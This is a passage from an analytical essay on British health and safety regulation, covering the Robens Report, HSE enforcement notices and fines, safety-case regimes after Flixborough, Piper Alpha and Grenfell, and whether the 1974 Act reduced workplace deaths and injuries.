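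The committee also thought criminal courts were the wrong place to deal with most breaches. Courts deal with what has already happened, and a fine does not repair the machine or train the supervisor. According to paragraph 261, the typical breach came from carelessness, ignorance, poor supervision or inefficiency, and few came from reckless indifference. Preparing cases also took up a lot of inspectors' time. These are better reasons to want a quicker remedy than to prosecute less, because managers can correct poor supervision if they have enough to lose. The committee conceded that inspectors valued the threat of prosecution and the bad local publicity that came with it.

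The Robens Report recommended that the new inspectorate's main aim be to prevent accidents and ill health through skilled advice. Some witnesses wanted one body to advise and another to enforce. The committee rejected this division and called the two tasks inseparable. A firm might be more candid with an adviser who could not prosecute it, but it could also ignore that adviser more easily.

The Robens committee proposed reserving prosecution for "offences of a flagrant, wilful or reckless nature" that had caused or could have caused serious injury (paragraph 263). It wanted maximum fines to rise considerably. It declined to name a figure, but mentioned a bill in Jersey that would raise one maximum tenfold. It also wanted higher penalties for repeat offenders and a clear statement that directors and managers could be prosecuted personally. It favoured licences for a few very hazardous activities.

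The Robens Report did not ask for more inspectors and based its plans on the roughly 1,000 already in post. Few of them were experts in occupational disease. A minister told the Commons in March 1972 that 26 specialist inspectors and 23 scientific staff worked full-time on industrial hygiene, which deals with hazards such as toxic dust and fumes (Hansard, 1972).

### The London asbestos factory

Paragraph 267 describes an asbestos firm in London whose employees won very substantial damages for asbestosis in 1970. Factory inspectors went there repeatedly from 1953 until the site shut in 1968. The inspectors knew that conditions were unsatisfactory and successfully prosecuted the firm in 1964, but they apparently never asked a court to order it to improve conditions or restrict its operations.

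Under the Factories Act, an inspector could already ask magistrates to stop the use of dangerous plant or premises, or to order repairs. Inspectors made only twelve such applications in 1970. The committee thought these powers were too narrow and often too drastic. It also thought inspectors were wary of the powers because they were unfamiliar with them.

The case is good evidence that a prosecution can succeed without removing the danger. But it also shows that inspectors left a power unused for years, and they might have done the same with any new power. The committee anticipated this objection in paragraph 279 and correctly replied that a clear policy and proper training would overcome any hesitation. According to Hansard (2004), HSE issued 10,900 notices in 1998–99 and 13,324 in 2002–03.

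### Improvement notices

Suppose an inspector visits the print shop and finds solvent-soaked rags in an open bin beside the press. Under the 1974 Act, an improvement notice would work as follows:

1. The inspector must believe that the owner is breaking a particular legal provision, or has broken one and will probably do so again. Section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the notice to name the provision and give reasons. No court is involved.
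2. The notice sets a deadline for putting the fault right. Section 23 lets the inspector refer to an approved code of practice and offer a choice of remedies, such as a lidded bin or removing the rags after every wash.
3. The owner normally has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and the deadline cannot fall before that period ends. An appeal suspends the notice. The tribunal can cancel the notice, confirm it or change it.
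4. An owner who neither wins an appeal nor complies in time commits a criminal offence.

This is close to what the committee proposed in paragraphs 269 to 275. It wanted tribunals to hear the appeals because they could discuss technical questions freely, with expert help and without anyone being on trial. If the case later reached a criminal court, the only issue would be whether the employer had complied with the notice. The committee suggested a shorter time limit for appeals, about a week, and a fine for every day of delay.

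The committee proposed letting inspectors order an employer to remedy "particular faults", but Parliament allowed such orders only for breaches of the law. The difference matters little in practice, because most serious faults breach the general duty.

A notice does not protect the owner from prosecution. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Improvement and prohibition notices*, reminds them that the same facts may also lead to a prosecution and that they should handle the evidence with that in mind.

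### Prohibition notices

If the guard on the press is broken and the operators are reaching between moving rollers, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice under section 22 to stop the work. There must be a risk of serious personal injury, but the inspector does not have to identify any breach of the law. The Act defines personal injury to include disease, so inspectors could have used this power at the asbestos factory.

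Parliament made the prohibition notice much stronger than the committee had proposed. In the committee's version, the notice would usually give the employer time to fix the problem before the ban began. If the employer ignored the ban, the inspector would apply to a court for an order, and only someone who broke that order would risk prison. In cases of imminent danger, the ban could start at once, and the employer could ask a court to lift it.

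Under the 1974 Act the notice is binding, and from the start breaching it could lead to up to two years in prison. The Act also allowed an immediate ban where the risk was imminent. Appeals go to the tribunal, but the ban stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. This is sensible because the operator of a wrongly restarted press could lose a hand, which is worse than the owner losing some output while a safe press is stopped.

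In *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, the lawyer Kevin Bridges writes that HSE recently issued its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, a firm that other employers pay to check their workers for early signs of disease. HSE found that the provider's staff were unqualified and unsupervised.

### Fines and sentencing

The 1974 Act set a maximum fine of £400 in magistrates' courts for most offences, but the higher courts could impose unlimited fines. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 raised the magistrates' maximum to £20,000 for most offences that still had a lower limit, and allowed prison sentences for most offences. Magistrates in England and Wales have been able to impose unlimited fines since 2015. SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview* gives the current maximum prison sentence as two years.

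Higher maximum fines have little effect if courts keep imposing small ones. The sentencing guideline that came into force in England and Wales in February 2016 addressed this by tying fines to a firm's size. The court first decides how blameworthy the firm was, then assesses the seriousness and likelihood of the harm it risked. These findings and the firm's turnover determine the starting point for the fine. In the worst category, this is £250,000 for a turnover of up to £2 million and £4 million for a turnover above £50 million. Because the fine depends on the risk of harm, a firm can face a heavy one even if nobody was hurt. This partly answers the committee's complaint that courts only deal with past events.

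Fines have risen sharply. FMLink's *HSE's Targeted Enforcement Improves Health and Safety in UK* (2005) gives an average of just under £19,000 per case in 2004–05, and DWF's *HSE statistics and falling prosecutions* gives £54,000 per conviction in 2014/15. In 2024/25 courts imposed over £33 million in fines in HSE's cases, or about £140,000 per conviction. The committee wanted fines that large firms would notice, and this has largely happened, though it took more than forty years.

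### Fewer staff, inspections and prosecutions

Section 18 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires HSE to make "adequate arrangements" for enforcing the law, but does not define "adequate". The amount of enforcement therefore depends largely on HSE's budget and priorities.

HSE's staff peaked at 4,545 in 1994. Its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) gives 2,986 full-time-equivalent staff and spending of £310 million. These totals are only a rough guide to the resources available for ordinary workplaces, because HSE has lost responsibility for railways and nuclear sites to other regulators and gained work on chemicals and the safety of tall buildings.

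The number of prosecutions has fallen much further. HSE brought 712 in 2004/05. It won convictions in 600 cases in 2014/15 and prosecuted 394 cases in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low*. HSE completed 246 prosecutions in 2024/25, and Bridges gives 265 for the latest year. The figure for 1970 counted offences, and one case can involve several, so it is not directly comparable with these.

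The conviction rate was 96 per cent in 2024/25. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports 88 per cent for the following year. Neither figure reliably measures how well HSE chooses its cases. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2018) pointed out that HSE did not publish how many cases it dropped or judges dismissed.

Notices fell too, from 13,324 in 2002–03 to 8,445 in 2004–05 and just over 4,400 in 2024/25, before rising to more than 4,800 in the latest year. HSE carried out 14,997 inspections that year, 14 per cent more than the year before. HSE (2026) gives a provisional total of 14,927 against a target of 14,000, not counting planned inspections of major hazard sites. The 300,000 visits of 1970 probably included many short calls that HSE would not now count as inspections, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

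These trends have also become harder to follow. HSE's *Enforcement* (2023) explains that enforcement figures no longer appear in HSE's annual statistics on injuries and ill health, only in its annual report.

### Tombs and Whyte's critique

The sociologists Tombs and Whyte (2010) argue in *A deadly consensus* that this decline exposes a weakness in the committee's model. The model assumes that many employers will comply willingly, and relies on unions and inspectors to put pressure on the rest. If either becomes weak, employers face less pressure, and self-regulation can turn into deregulation without any change in the law.

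They also think the model makes such cuts easy to defend, because if most firms want to be safe, a government can present fewer inspections as better targeting. They trace this reasoning through the Labour governments after 1997, and especially through a review by Sir Philip Hampton. The review covered 63 major regulators, according to the Open University's *Social murder*. In 2005 Hampton recommended more advice and up to a third fewer inspections. The Health and Safety Commission drew up plans that year to cut inspections by a third.

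Their figures show a steep fall in enforcement. Prosecutions halved between 1999/2000 and 2007/08, and the number of front-line inspectors fell from 1,508 in 2003 to 1,333 in 2008. Investigations of major injuries fell by 43 per cent in the five years to 2006/07. Whyte later told the University of Liverpool that HSE investigated only a third of amputations.

The fall in prosecutions is the least persuasive part of this evidence, because the committee wanted fewer prosecutions and larger fines, and that is roughly what happened. But it also expected notices to take over much of the role of prosecution, so if the model had worked as planned, notices would have risen as prosecutions fell. Instead, improvement notices fell by 44 per cent between 2002/03 and 2007/08, more steeply than prosecutions. Tombs and Whyte chose a peak year as their starting point, and improvement notices in 2007/08 were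 still 2 per cent above their 1997/98 level. However, the total number of notices has since fallen much further, which supports their argument.

In 2005 HSE's acting chief executive, Justin McCracken, gave another explanation. He said that firms were reporting fewer accidents and cases of ill health, and that HSE was choosing its investigations better, so that more of them led to prosecution. This may well explain some of the decline, but fewer accidents cannot explain why HSE investigated a much smaller share of the injuries that firms did report. In 2004 the inspectors' union, Prospect, called for twice as many field inspectors, and a Commons committee agreed.

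Tombs and Whyte go too far in treating continuing deaths and injuries as proof that self-regulation has failed. Accidents happen under every system, and Tombs and Whyte offer no comparison with a stricter one. They admit that they cannot say whether the cuts will kill or injure more workers, because they consider the injury figures too flawed to show it. In *Dangerous Times*, Tombs (2017) still thought HSE's power to enforce the law lacked credibility.

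### The case for selective inspection

Even a much larger inspectorate would have to choose which workplaces to visit. The committee argued in paragraphs 217 to 219 that inspectors should choose using accident statistics, technical information and local knowledge, rather than visit everyone in turn. Visits to a tiny firm with few hazards, or to a large one with excellent precautions, take time that inspectors could spend somewhere dangerous. This argument is sound whatever the size of the budget. It does not justify cutting the budget, although governments have used it that way.

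Selective inspection depends on knowing where the dangers are. Tombs and Whyte point out that a regulator that leaves firms to regulate themselves depends on them for much of its information, which they can withhold. A firm that hides its accidents, as many did in the 1960s, will look safe in the statistics and so may get fewer visits.

HSE has other sources, and more than 2,700 of its inspections in 2024/25 followed intelligence it had received. But workers are less likely to complain if they fear for their jobs or have no union, and a disease that takes twenty years to appear may prompt no complaints at all. The committee thought occasional spot checks would be enough to keep a general watch on industry. If HSE chose some of the firms for these checks at random, it would also learn how often firms that appear safe from its records are breaking the law.

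## Licences and safety cases for high-hazard industries

Selective inspection is useful only if an inspector who arrives late can still do some good. At a site that stores thousands of tons of liquefied gas, the first serious failure may kill hundreds of people, many of whom never worked there. The Robens committee recommended licences or other direct controls for such sites, run by a special unit of experts, rather than leaving them to ordinary self-regulation. British law has since gone further in the same direction, usually after a disaster.

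### What the committee recommended

Paragraphs 294 to 310 of the Robens Report concern substances such as petroleum, chlorine and liquefied petroleum gas, which industry was storing on a far larger scale than twenty years earlier. In September 1970, while the committee was sitting, a gas depot in a built-up part of London caught fire and burning containers flew into nearby houses.

The existing controls had large gaps. Home Office inspectors supervised even small explosives factories closely, but a tiny local authority with no qualified staff could license a huge petroleum store, and some equally dangerous substances needed no licence at all. Planning law did not fill these gaps, because a firm could often replace a harmless process with a hazardous one in the same building without seeking permission, and a council that depended on one large employer might hesitate to restrict that employer.

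The committee proposed to build its special unit from the Home Office's explosives inspectors and the Factory Inspectorate's chemical branch, and to have it enforce the controls and advise councils. In paragraph 321 the committee also asked for powers to require prior approval of new types of installation that used flammable or explosive substances. Requiring approval fits the committee's wish to concentrate inspectors on the most serious problems, though it gives firms much less freedom to choose their own precautions.

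The committee still wanted licences to be rare. Many witnesses had asked for more of them, and some wanted every works manager to be licensed. The committee objected in paragraph 281 that criteria broad enough to fit very different workplaces would mean little, and that licensing takes a lot of staff. It also feared that firms would come to see the licensing authority as responsible for controlling the risk. This repeats its argument about apathy, and it had no more evidence for it here, though the argument is more plausible when an official has formally given a firm permission to go ahead. The objections about vagueness and staffing are much weaker where sites are few and the hazard is well defined, which is also relevant to bills to license AI models. The committee accepted licences for bulk stores of dangerous chemicals and for work such as demolition.

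### Flixborough

Nypro made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon, at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. Dutch State Mines owned 55 per cent of the company and the National Coal Board owned the rest. The Board took its share in 1967, when Robens was its chairman. Part of the works passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a row of six reactors at 155°C and high pressure.

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, which had a crack about six feet long. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the court of inquiry, describes how managers met the following morning and decided to remove the damaged reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Each reactor stood lower than the one before it,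 so the pipe needed a bend at each end. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe was ready by the evening of 29 March.

Nypro's engineers checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but nobody calculated what the pressure would do to a bent pipe held between two flexible bellows. The pressure pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, and because the two ends were not in line, this force tended to turn the assembly and buckle the pipe. The bellows manufacturer clearly warned in its guide against such an arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted the guide.

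The pipe gave way on Saturday 1 June, while Parliament was still considering the safety bill. A cloud of vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been on site on a weekday.

Nobody at the works was qualified to see the problem. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. His stand-in had an electrical qualification, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers. An experienced engineer at a Coal Board subsidiary was available to advise, but nobody asked him. He told the inquiry that he would have kept the plant shut until someone had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack.

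The court found that Nypro was safety-conscious and had not knowingly put production first, although managers had overlooked the danger because they wanted to restart quickly. Apathy therefore explains little about Flixborough. The managers mistook a difficult piece of engineering for a routine plumbing job, and self-regulation cannot control a danger that nobody in the firm recognises.

Licensing had also failed. Nypro was storing about 434,000 gallons of flammable liquids, but its licences covered only 8,500. The court said this had not contributed to the explosion, but that such an ineffective system was useless.

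An old-fashioned rule might have done more good. Regulations already controlled modifications to steam boilers, and the court wanted to extend them to pressure systems containing hazardous materials, with a competent person testing each system after any significant change. According to Hansard (1975), Harold Walker, the employment minister, told the Commons he was "astonished" that no regulations covered processes like Nypro's, and he asked for some urgently. The regulations were not introduced until 1989.

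### The major hazards committee

In October 1974 the government appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards under Bryan Harvey, a former chief inspector of factories who had warned about large chemical plants in the late 1960s. *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001* (Sirrs, 2016) shows how little officials knew. Jim McQuaid, a former chief scientist at HSE, recalled that regulators "didn't really know what was going on behind the factory fence", because operators of large chemical plants had no duty to tell them. Harvey's committee recommended compulsory notification in 1976, and regulations introduced it in 1982. Williams (1992) summarises the committee's strategy as identifying the hazardous sites, controlling them, and limiting the harm if control failed.

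Officials also had to change their view of risk. According to McQuaid, they had assumed that a well-designed and well-managed plant would never fail. From 1976 HSE studied the crowded oil, gas and chemical sites on Canvey Island in Essex, and estimated the probability of particular accidents, such as the failure of a storage tank. McQuaid thought that only the space and nuclear programmes had made such estimates before.

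In 1979 Harvey's committee advised against strict licensing because it thought licensing moved responsibility away from the operator and discouraged innovation. These reasons were close to those of the Robens committee. Harvey's committee preferred what it called "supervised self-regulation", a phrase Cullen (1996) quotes in *The Development of Safety Legislation*.

The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 followed this advice and implemented a European directive prompted by the 1976 release of toxic dioxin at Seveso, Italy. Manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances had to send HSE a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough to go ahead. It had to show that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. Some AI developers have since adopted the term "safety case".

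Sirrs describes the 1984 system as one of prior permission. Cullen is more exact, explaining that HSE did not formally accept a safety case but could demand improvements until it was satisfied with the information. The regulations that replaced this system in 1999 came closer to requiring permission, because the operator of a new high-hazard site had to wait for the regulator's conclusions before building.

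### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. According to Hansard (1990), Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, believed this caused the first gas leak. The explosions and fire that followed killed 167 people.

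The law offshore was largely prescriptive. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes it as a set of rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation and relied on inspection. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions. But a minister told the Commons that Cullen thought the system focused too little on how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). Senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well, and they had not prepared people on the platform for a major emergency. As at the London asbestos factory, the greatest danger remained after prosecutions for particular faults.

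This looks like a failure of prescriptive rules, but Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, wrote that the oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms". Both accounts may be right, since rigid rules do not constrain a company much if the inspectors are weak or too close to the industry. The Department of Energy was responsible for both safety and oil production, but in 1980 most members of an official committee under J. H. Burgoyne had chosen to leave safety with it.

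Cullen recommended giving the job to a new division of HSE and requiring a safety case for every installation. Barrell (1992) records that the government immediately accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

### How an offshore safety case works

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 set up the system, and later regulations have revised it without changing the main steps:

1. The operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a collision with a ship. It estimates how likely each one is and how many people it might kill.
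2. It shows that its precautions reduce these risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Mansfield (1992) lists the analyses that Cullen wanted, which cover fire, the survival of emergency systems, smoke and gas in the living quarters, and evacuation. The central calculation is whether people could shelter from an accident and then get off.
3. It describes its system for managing safety, including how it audits its own performance.
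4. It sends the case to HSE, whose specialists assess it and decide whether to accept it. Since 30 November 1995 it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case.
5. It must then follow the procedures in the case or face prosecution. Before making a material change, it must revise the case and obtain HSE's acceptance again.

The last step would have stopped the Flixborough pipe only if someone at Nypro had recognised that the pipe was a material change.

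Acceptance means HSE is satisfied with the argument and evidence in the document. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and Pape (1992) stresses that it does not reduce the operator's responsibility. In law, this answers the Robens committee's worry that responsibility would pass to the licensor. It is harder to know whether managers still feel fully responsible after government specialists have examined and accepted their plans.

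Cullen described the result as self-regulation "fenced with criminal sanctions", which is very close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. He also thought some precautions should stay compulsory whatever an operator argued. After Piper Alpha, for example, the government required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines.

### Whether safety cases work

The early evidence was encouraging but weak. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed managers at 21 companies for the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Most supported the idea of safety cases and said it had focused attention on the biggest risks. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report.

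HSE estimated that the industry would have spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. It also reported a substantial reduction in risk, but based this on operators' own figures in a limited number of safety cases. Workers said they felt more confident, but this does not show that they were safer.

Managers complained about paperwork, and some doubted the numerical risk estimates, which outside contractors often produced because companies lacked the expertise. This is a serious weakness, since a company can then hold an accepted safety case without understanding its own hazards.

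In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because they assumed it was safe after decades of flying.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Buncefield MIIB final report volume 2b* records that the onshore depot at Buncefield in Hertfordshire came under the successor to the 1984 regulations when it exploded on 11 December 2005. Petrol had overflowed from a tank with a stuck gauge. Nobody died, largely because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning. Operators should plan for failures such as a faulty gauge, though one explosion does not show that the regime is useless.

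### Nuclear site licences

Nuclear power stations already needed licences when the Robens committee met. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the government could control their design, construction and operation. Cullen explains that this form of control is justified where the hazard, or the public's perception of it, is so great that no other form would be adequate.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has taken over this work from HSE, attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. Many of them require the operator to make adequate arrangements for some aspect of safety but leave the details to the operator, so even nuclear law is largely goal-setting. One condition requires safety cases. Two others deal with the mistakes made at Flixborough. The operator must classify modifications by their importance to safety, and must control any change in organisation or staffing that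 could affect safety, such as leaving a key engineering post empty.

An offshore operator needs HSE's acceptance mainly when it submits its safety case or makes a material change. The nuclear regulator can also set points during construction or operation at which work must stop until the regulator gives permission to continue.

Such close supervision is expensive. Sirrs notes that HSE's total staff fell by 3 per cent in 1982/83, while the number working on nuclear and other hazardous installations rose. Licences can also be a clumsy way to enforce everyday precautions, because a regulator with no penalty milder than revocation may be reluctant to act at all. According to Cullen, the inquiry into the drilling rig Sea Gem reported in 1967 that the only way to enforce safety procedures on the rig had been to revoke the licence.

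### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a polyethylene core, and polyethylene is a plastic that burns fiercely.

Building regulations are separate from workplace safety law, but since the 1980s they have had a similar design. They required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", having regard to the building's height, use and position. Official guidance suggested ways to comply. Like an approved code of practice, it was not binding, but courts could take it into account.

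The public inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded in 2019 that the walls did not meet the requirement. The goal was therefore adequate, but nobody had made sure the building met it. The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Arconic had concealed how badly its panels burned in the form used on the tower. Celotex had added fire-resistant boards to a test of its insulation and left them out of its account of the test.

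The inquiry also found that the bodies that tested and certified products had not been rigorous or independent enough. The responsible government department knew about the danger by 2016 but failed to act, at a time when cutting regulation dominated its thinking. The people who chose the materials each thought somebody else was responsible for checking them. Many in the industry treated the guidance, which was itself defective, as if it were the law, even though goal-setting law was supposed to make people think for themselves.

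A ban on combustible cladding would have been much harder to get round at Grenfell than a requirement that walls be adequate. The government introduced such a ban for new tall residential buildings in 2018, and it passes the test in paragraph 146 of the Robens Report because both the danger and the remedy are easy to describe. Defenders of goal-setting can fairly say that dishonest manufacturers and weak regulators would undermine any system. Grenfell was also not purely self-regulated, because the local council's building control department had to check the work, though it failed to do so properly.

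The Building Safety Act 2022, which followed a review by former HSE chair Dame Judith Hackitt, made approval much stricter. In England, developers of residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high now need approval from a national Building Safety Regulator before construction starts and again before anyone moves in, and they can no longer choose who checks their work. Fire safety is also reviewed at the planning stage. Once a block is occupied, whoever is responsible for it must prepare a safety case report.

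The Robens committee's warning about the burden of licensing has proved accurate here. The regulator was supposed to decide within 12 weeks whether construction of a new building could start, but in 2025 many developers waited more than six months.

### Whether these regimes extend the Robens approach

There is a good argument that licences and safety cases fit the Robens approach. The committee recommended direct controls for large hazards. Under a safety case, the law sets the goal, and the company that writes the case still has to find the hazards, choose the precautions and take responsibility for them. Offshore, safety cases replaced many detailed rules, and the managers surveyed for HSE were more worried about a return to prescription than about the safety case.

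But licensing and safety case regimes also limit self-regulation, because a notice or a fine is little use after an explosion. Under the general duty, a firm can start work on its own judgement, and an inspector may or may not come later. The operator of an oil platform has to convince a regulator that it can work safely before it starts.

This second view captures the more important change. Good firms were already assessing their hazards in 1972, whereas prior permission takes a decision away from the firm and needs a regulator with enough experts to make it well. The committee accepted prior permission for sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Parliament and ministers have since extended it to oil platforms and tall blocks of flats, each time after many people had died. The committee had complained that the laws it wanted to replace were also made in response to disasters.

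## What happened to deaths and injuries after 1974

Accidents at work killed 651 people in Great Britain in 1974, as Löfstedt noted in *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), a review of safety law for the government. In the year to March 2026 they killed 126, a provisional figure that HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) describes as the lowest for any year outside the coronavirus pandemic.

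The earlier figure covers only employees, but the later one includes the self-employed, who made up about a third of the dead. Deaths among employees alone fell by 87 per cent, from 651 to about 84. The death rate fell by about as much, from 2.9 per 100,000 in 1974, according to Esbester, to 0.37 in 2025/26. At the 1974 rate, nearly 1,000 of today's workers would die each year.

In *What difference did Robens make?* (2022), Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, found that the death rate fell by a similar 88 per cent between the mid-1970s and the late 2010s, an average of 4.8 per cent a year. The rate fell by 5.2 per cent a year until 2009/10 and then barely moved for a decade, though HSE now thinks the decline has slowed rather than stopped. Spence also estimated that the non-fatal injury rate fell by 72 per cent between 1986/87 and 2019/20.

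These are large improvements, but they do not show how much the Act achieved. Britain would have had some safety law without it, and work was becoming safer for other reasons.

### The trend before the Act

Deaths at work were already falling in the 1960s, by 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970 according to Spence. If the death rate had kept falling at that speed, it would have dropped by nearly 80 per cent by the late 2010s even without the Act. The actual rate ended up about 40 per cent below that trend.

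On this comparison, the Act accounts for at most that gap, and the size of the gap depends on how one measures the decline in the 1960s. Spence averaged three years at each end of the decade. The committee's totals for 1961 and 1970 give a fall of 4.3 per cent a year. If that trend had continued, the rate would have fallen by about 85 per cent, close to the actual fall.

The Act looks better when compared with a longer period. Between the first decade of the twentieth century and the 1960s, the death rate among factory workers fell by only about 2.2 per cent a year, less than half the later rate of decline. The committee also feared that the progress of the 1960s would not continue under the old law. If it was right, the Act deserves more credit.

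The contrast looks sharper for non-fatal injuries, which rose by 1.2 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell by 4 per cent a year after 1986/87. But better reporting may explain some of the rise, and Spence's series starts twelve years after the Act, so it omits the years when a new law might have had its greatest effect.

### Fewer dangerous jobs

In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in mines and quarries, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Employment in mining and quarrying fell from over 527,000 in 1961 to about 164,000 in 1981, according to *Il/legitimate risks?* (Almond and Esbester, 2016). Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 26.9 per cent in 1974 to 7.6 per cent in 2016. When workers move from mines to offices, fewer die at work even if mines and offices are as dangerous as before.

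The death rate seems to be an ordinary rate, not adjusted for these changes, although Esbester describes its fall as taking them into account. A rate of 2.9 per 100,000 with 651 deaths implies a workforce of about 22 million, which is roughly the number of employees Britain had.

Davies and Jones (2005), in *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, tried to measure the effect for non-fatal injuries. Working at the University of Warwick with HSE funding, they proceeded as follows:

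1. They sorted employees into 49 occupations and took the injury rate for each in 2002/03, adjusted for under-reporting.
2. They applied those fixed rates to the mix of occupations in every year back to 1986. This gave the injury rate Britain would have had if each job had always been as safe as it was in 2002/03.
3. They compared this expected rate with the actual one. Any fall in the expected rate came from people moving into safer jobs, and the rest of the actual fall came from something else.

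The expected rate of major injuries fell from 84 to 67 per 100,000 employees per quarter, and the expected rate of injuries causing more than three days off work fell from 360 to 289. Both expected rates fell by about 20 per cent, while the actual rates fell by about a third.

Davies and Jones concluded that the change in occupations explained about half the improvement. Spence, using the same study, says 60 per cent, apparently by dividing 20 per cent by a third. But the 20 per cent and the third are measured from different starting points, because the actual rates in 1986 were higher than the expected ones. In terms of injuries, the change in jobs explains 17 of a fall of about 30 in the major injury rate and 71 of a fall of about 142 in the other rate, so "about half" is the better summary.

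The law explains at most part of the other half. That half includes any real improvement in safety within each occupation, but also changes in working hours, part-time work and how long people stay in a job, which matters because injuries are most common in the first few months. The method could also understate the effect of the shift away from manual work. No injury rates by occupation existed before 2002/03, and if manual work was more dangerous in 1986 than it was later, the shift prevented more injuries than the calculation allows.

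A second analysis in the same study is less favourable to the Act. Davies and Jones used survey data to predict each worker's risk of injury from occupation, hours, time in the job and other characteristics. Between 1993 and 2004 the predicted injury rates closely followed the actual ones, and no industry improved by more than the changes in its workforce would suggest. There is little sign that the same job done by the same sort of person became much safer, at least in those years.

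For deaths, the change in industries seems to matter less. Löfstedt cites HSE research attributing 24 per cent of the fall in the death rate over about ten years to the move away from manufacturing and heavy industry. The share since 1974 may well be larger, because most of the coal industry had closed before those ten years began. But even if pit closures had ended all mining deaths, they would account for at most about 150 of the 525 fewer deaths a year.

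### Medicine, counting and European law

Better emergency medicine must have saved some injured workers who would have died in 1974. Spence mentions this effect but does not estimate its size. Better medicine cannot explain the fall in injuries, because a worker who survives still counts as injured.

Changes in what officials count affect the injury figures more than the death figures. Since 2012, for example, employers have had to report injuries that keep someone off work for more than seven days, rather than more than three. Spence used a household survey for the later years partly to avoid such breaks, and adjusted the death figures to make their coverage consistent. The death figures still leave out workers killed on the roads, at sea and in the air. If more people now drive for a living, some of the danger may have moved onto the roads, where these statistics do not record it.

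The effect of European law is harder to separate from that of the Act. Löfstedt reports that 41 of the 65 sets of health and safety regulations introduced between 1997 and 2009 originated in the European Union. European directives cannot explain the first part of the fall in the death rate, since the main ones took effect in 1993, when the rate had been falling quickly for almost two decades. The fall did not obviously speed up afterwards either, as the only change of trend Spence identifies is the slowdown around 2009/10. But from 1993 inspectors were enforcing both kinds of law in the same workplaces, and nobody can tell from national figures which did more.

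### The same fall in other countries

If the Act was the main cause, deaths should have fallen faster in Britain than in countries with different laws. Spence compared large industrial countries that had at least 25 years of reasonably consistent figures.

| Country | Period | Fall in death rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990–2015 | 82% | 7.2% |
| Great Britain | 1974–2019/20 | 88% | 4.8% |
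| Poland | 1975–2015 | 84% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 1985–2018 | 77% | 4.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2019 | 81% | 4.5% |
| France | 1974–2015 | 84% | 4.4% |
| Japan | 1979–2020 | 82% | 4.2% |
| United States | 1992–2018 | 24% | 1.1% |

Britain's record on fatal injuries was good, but hardly better than that of Poland, which had a communist government for the first fourteen years covered by its data. Similar falls under such different systems suggest that much of the improvement had common causes, such as safer machinery and fewer people in heavy industry. Britain's lead is clearer for non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent in France and 2 per cent in Spain, though Germany's fell by 4.4 per cent.

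Spence assumed, without checking, that none of these countries had a system like Britain's. This probably makes the comparison unfair to the committee's ideas, because many countries have borrowed from the Robens Report and European law spread the duty to assess risks. If the ideas worked, other countries would have improved too, and Britain would not stand out.

Britain also has one of the lowest death rates in Europe. In 2018 the United Kingdom's rate, adjusted for its mix of industries, was 0.61 per 100,000, about half the European Union average of 1.17. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2026) cites a new comparison with 35 other countries as further evidence of Britain's good standing. But the committee's tables showed that Britain already compared favourably with other countries before the Act, so a low rate today is weak evidence that the Act caused it.

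### How much credit the Act deserves

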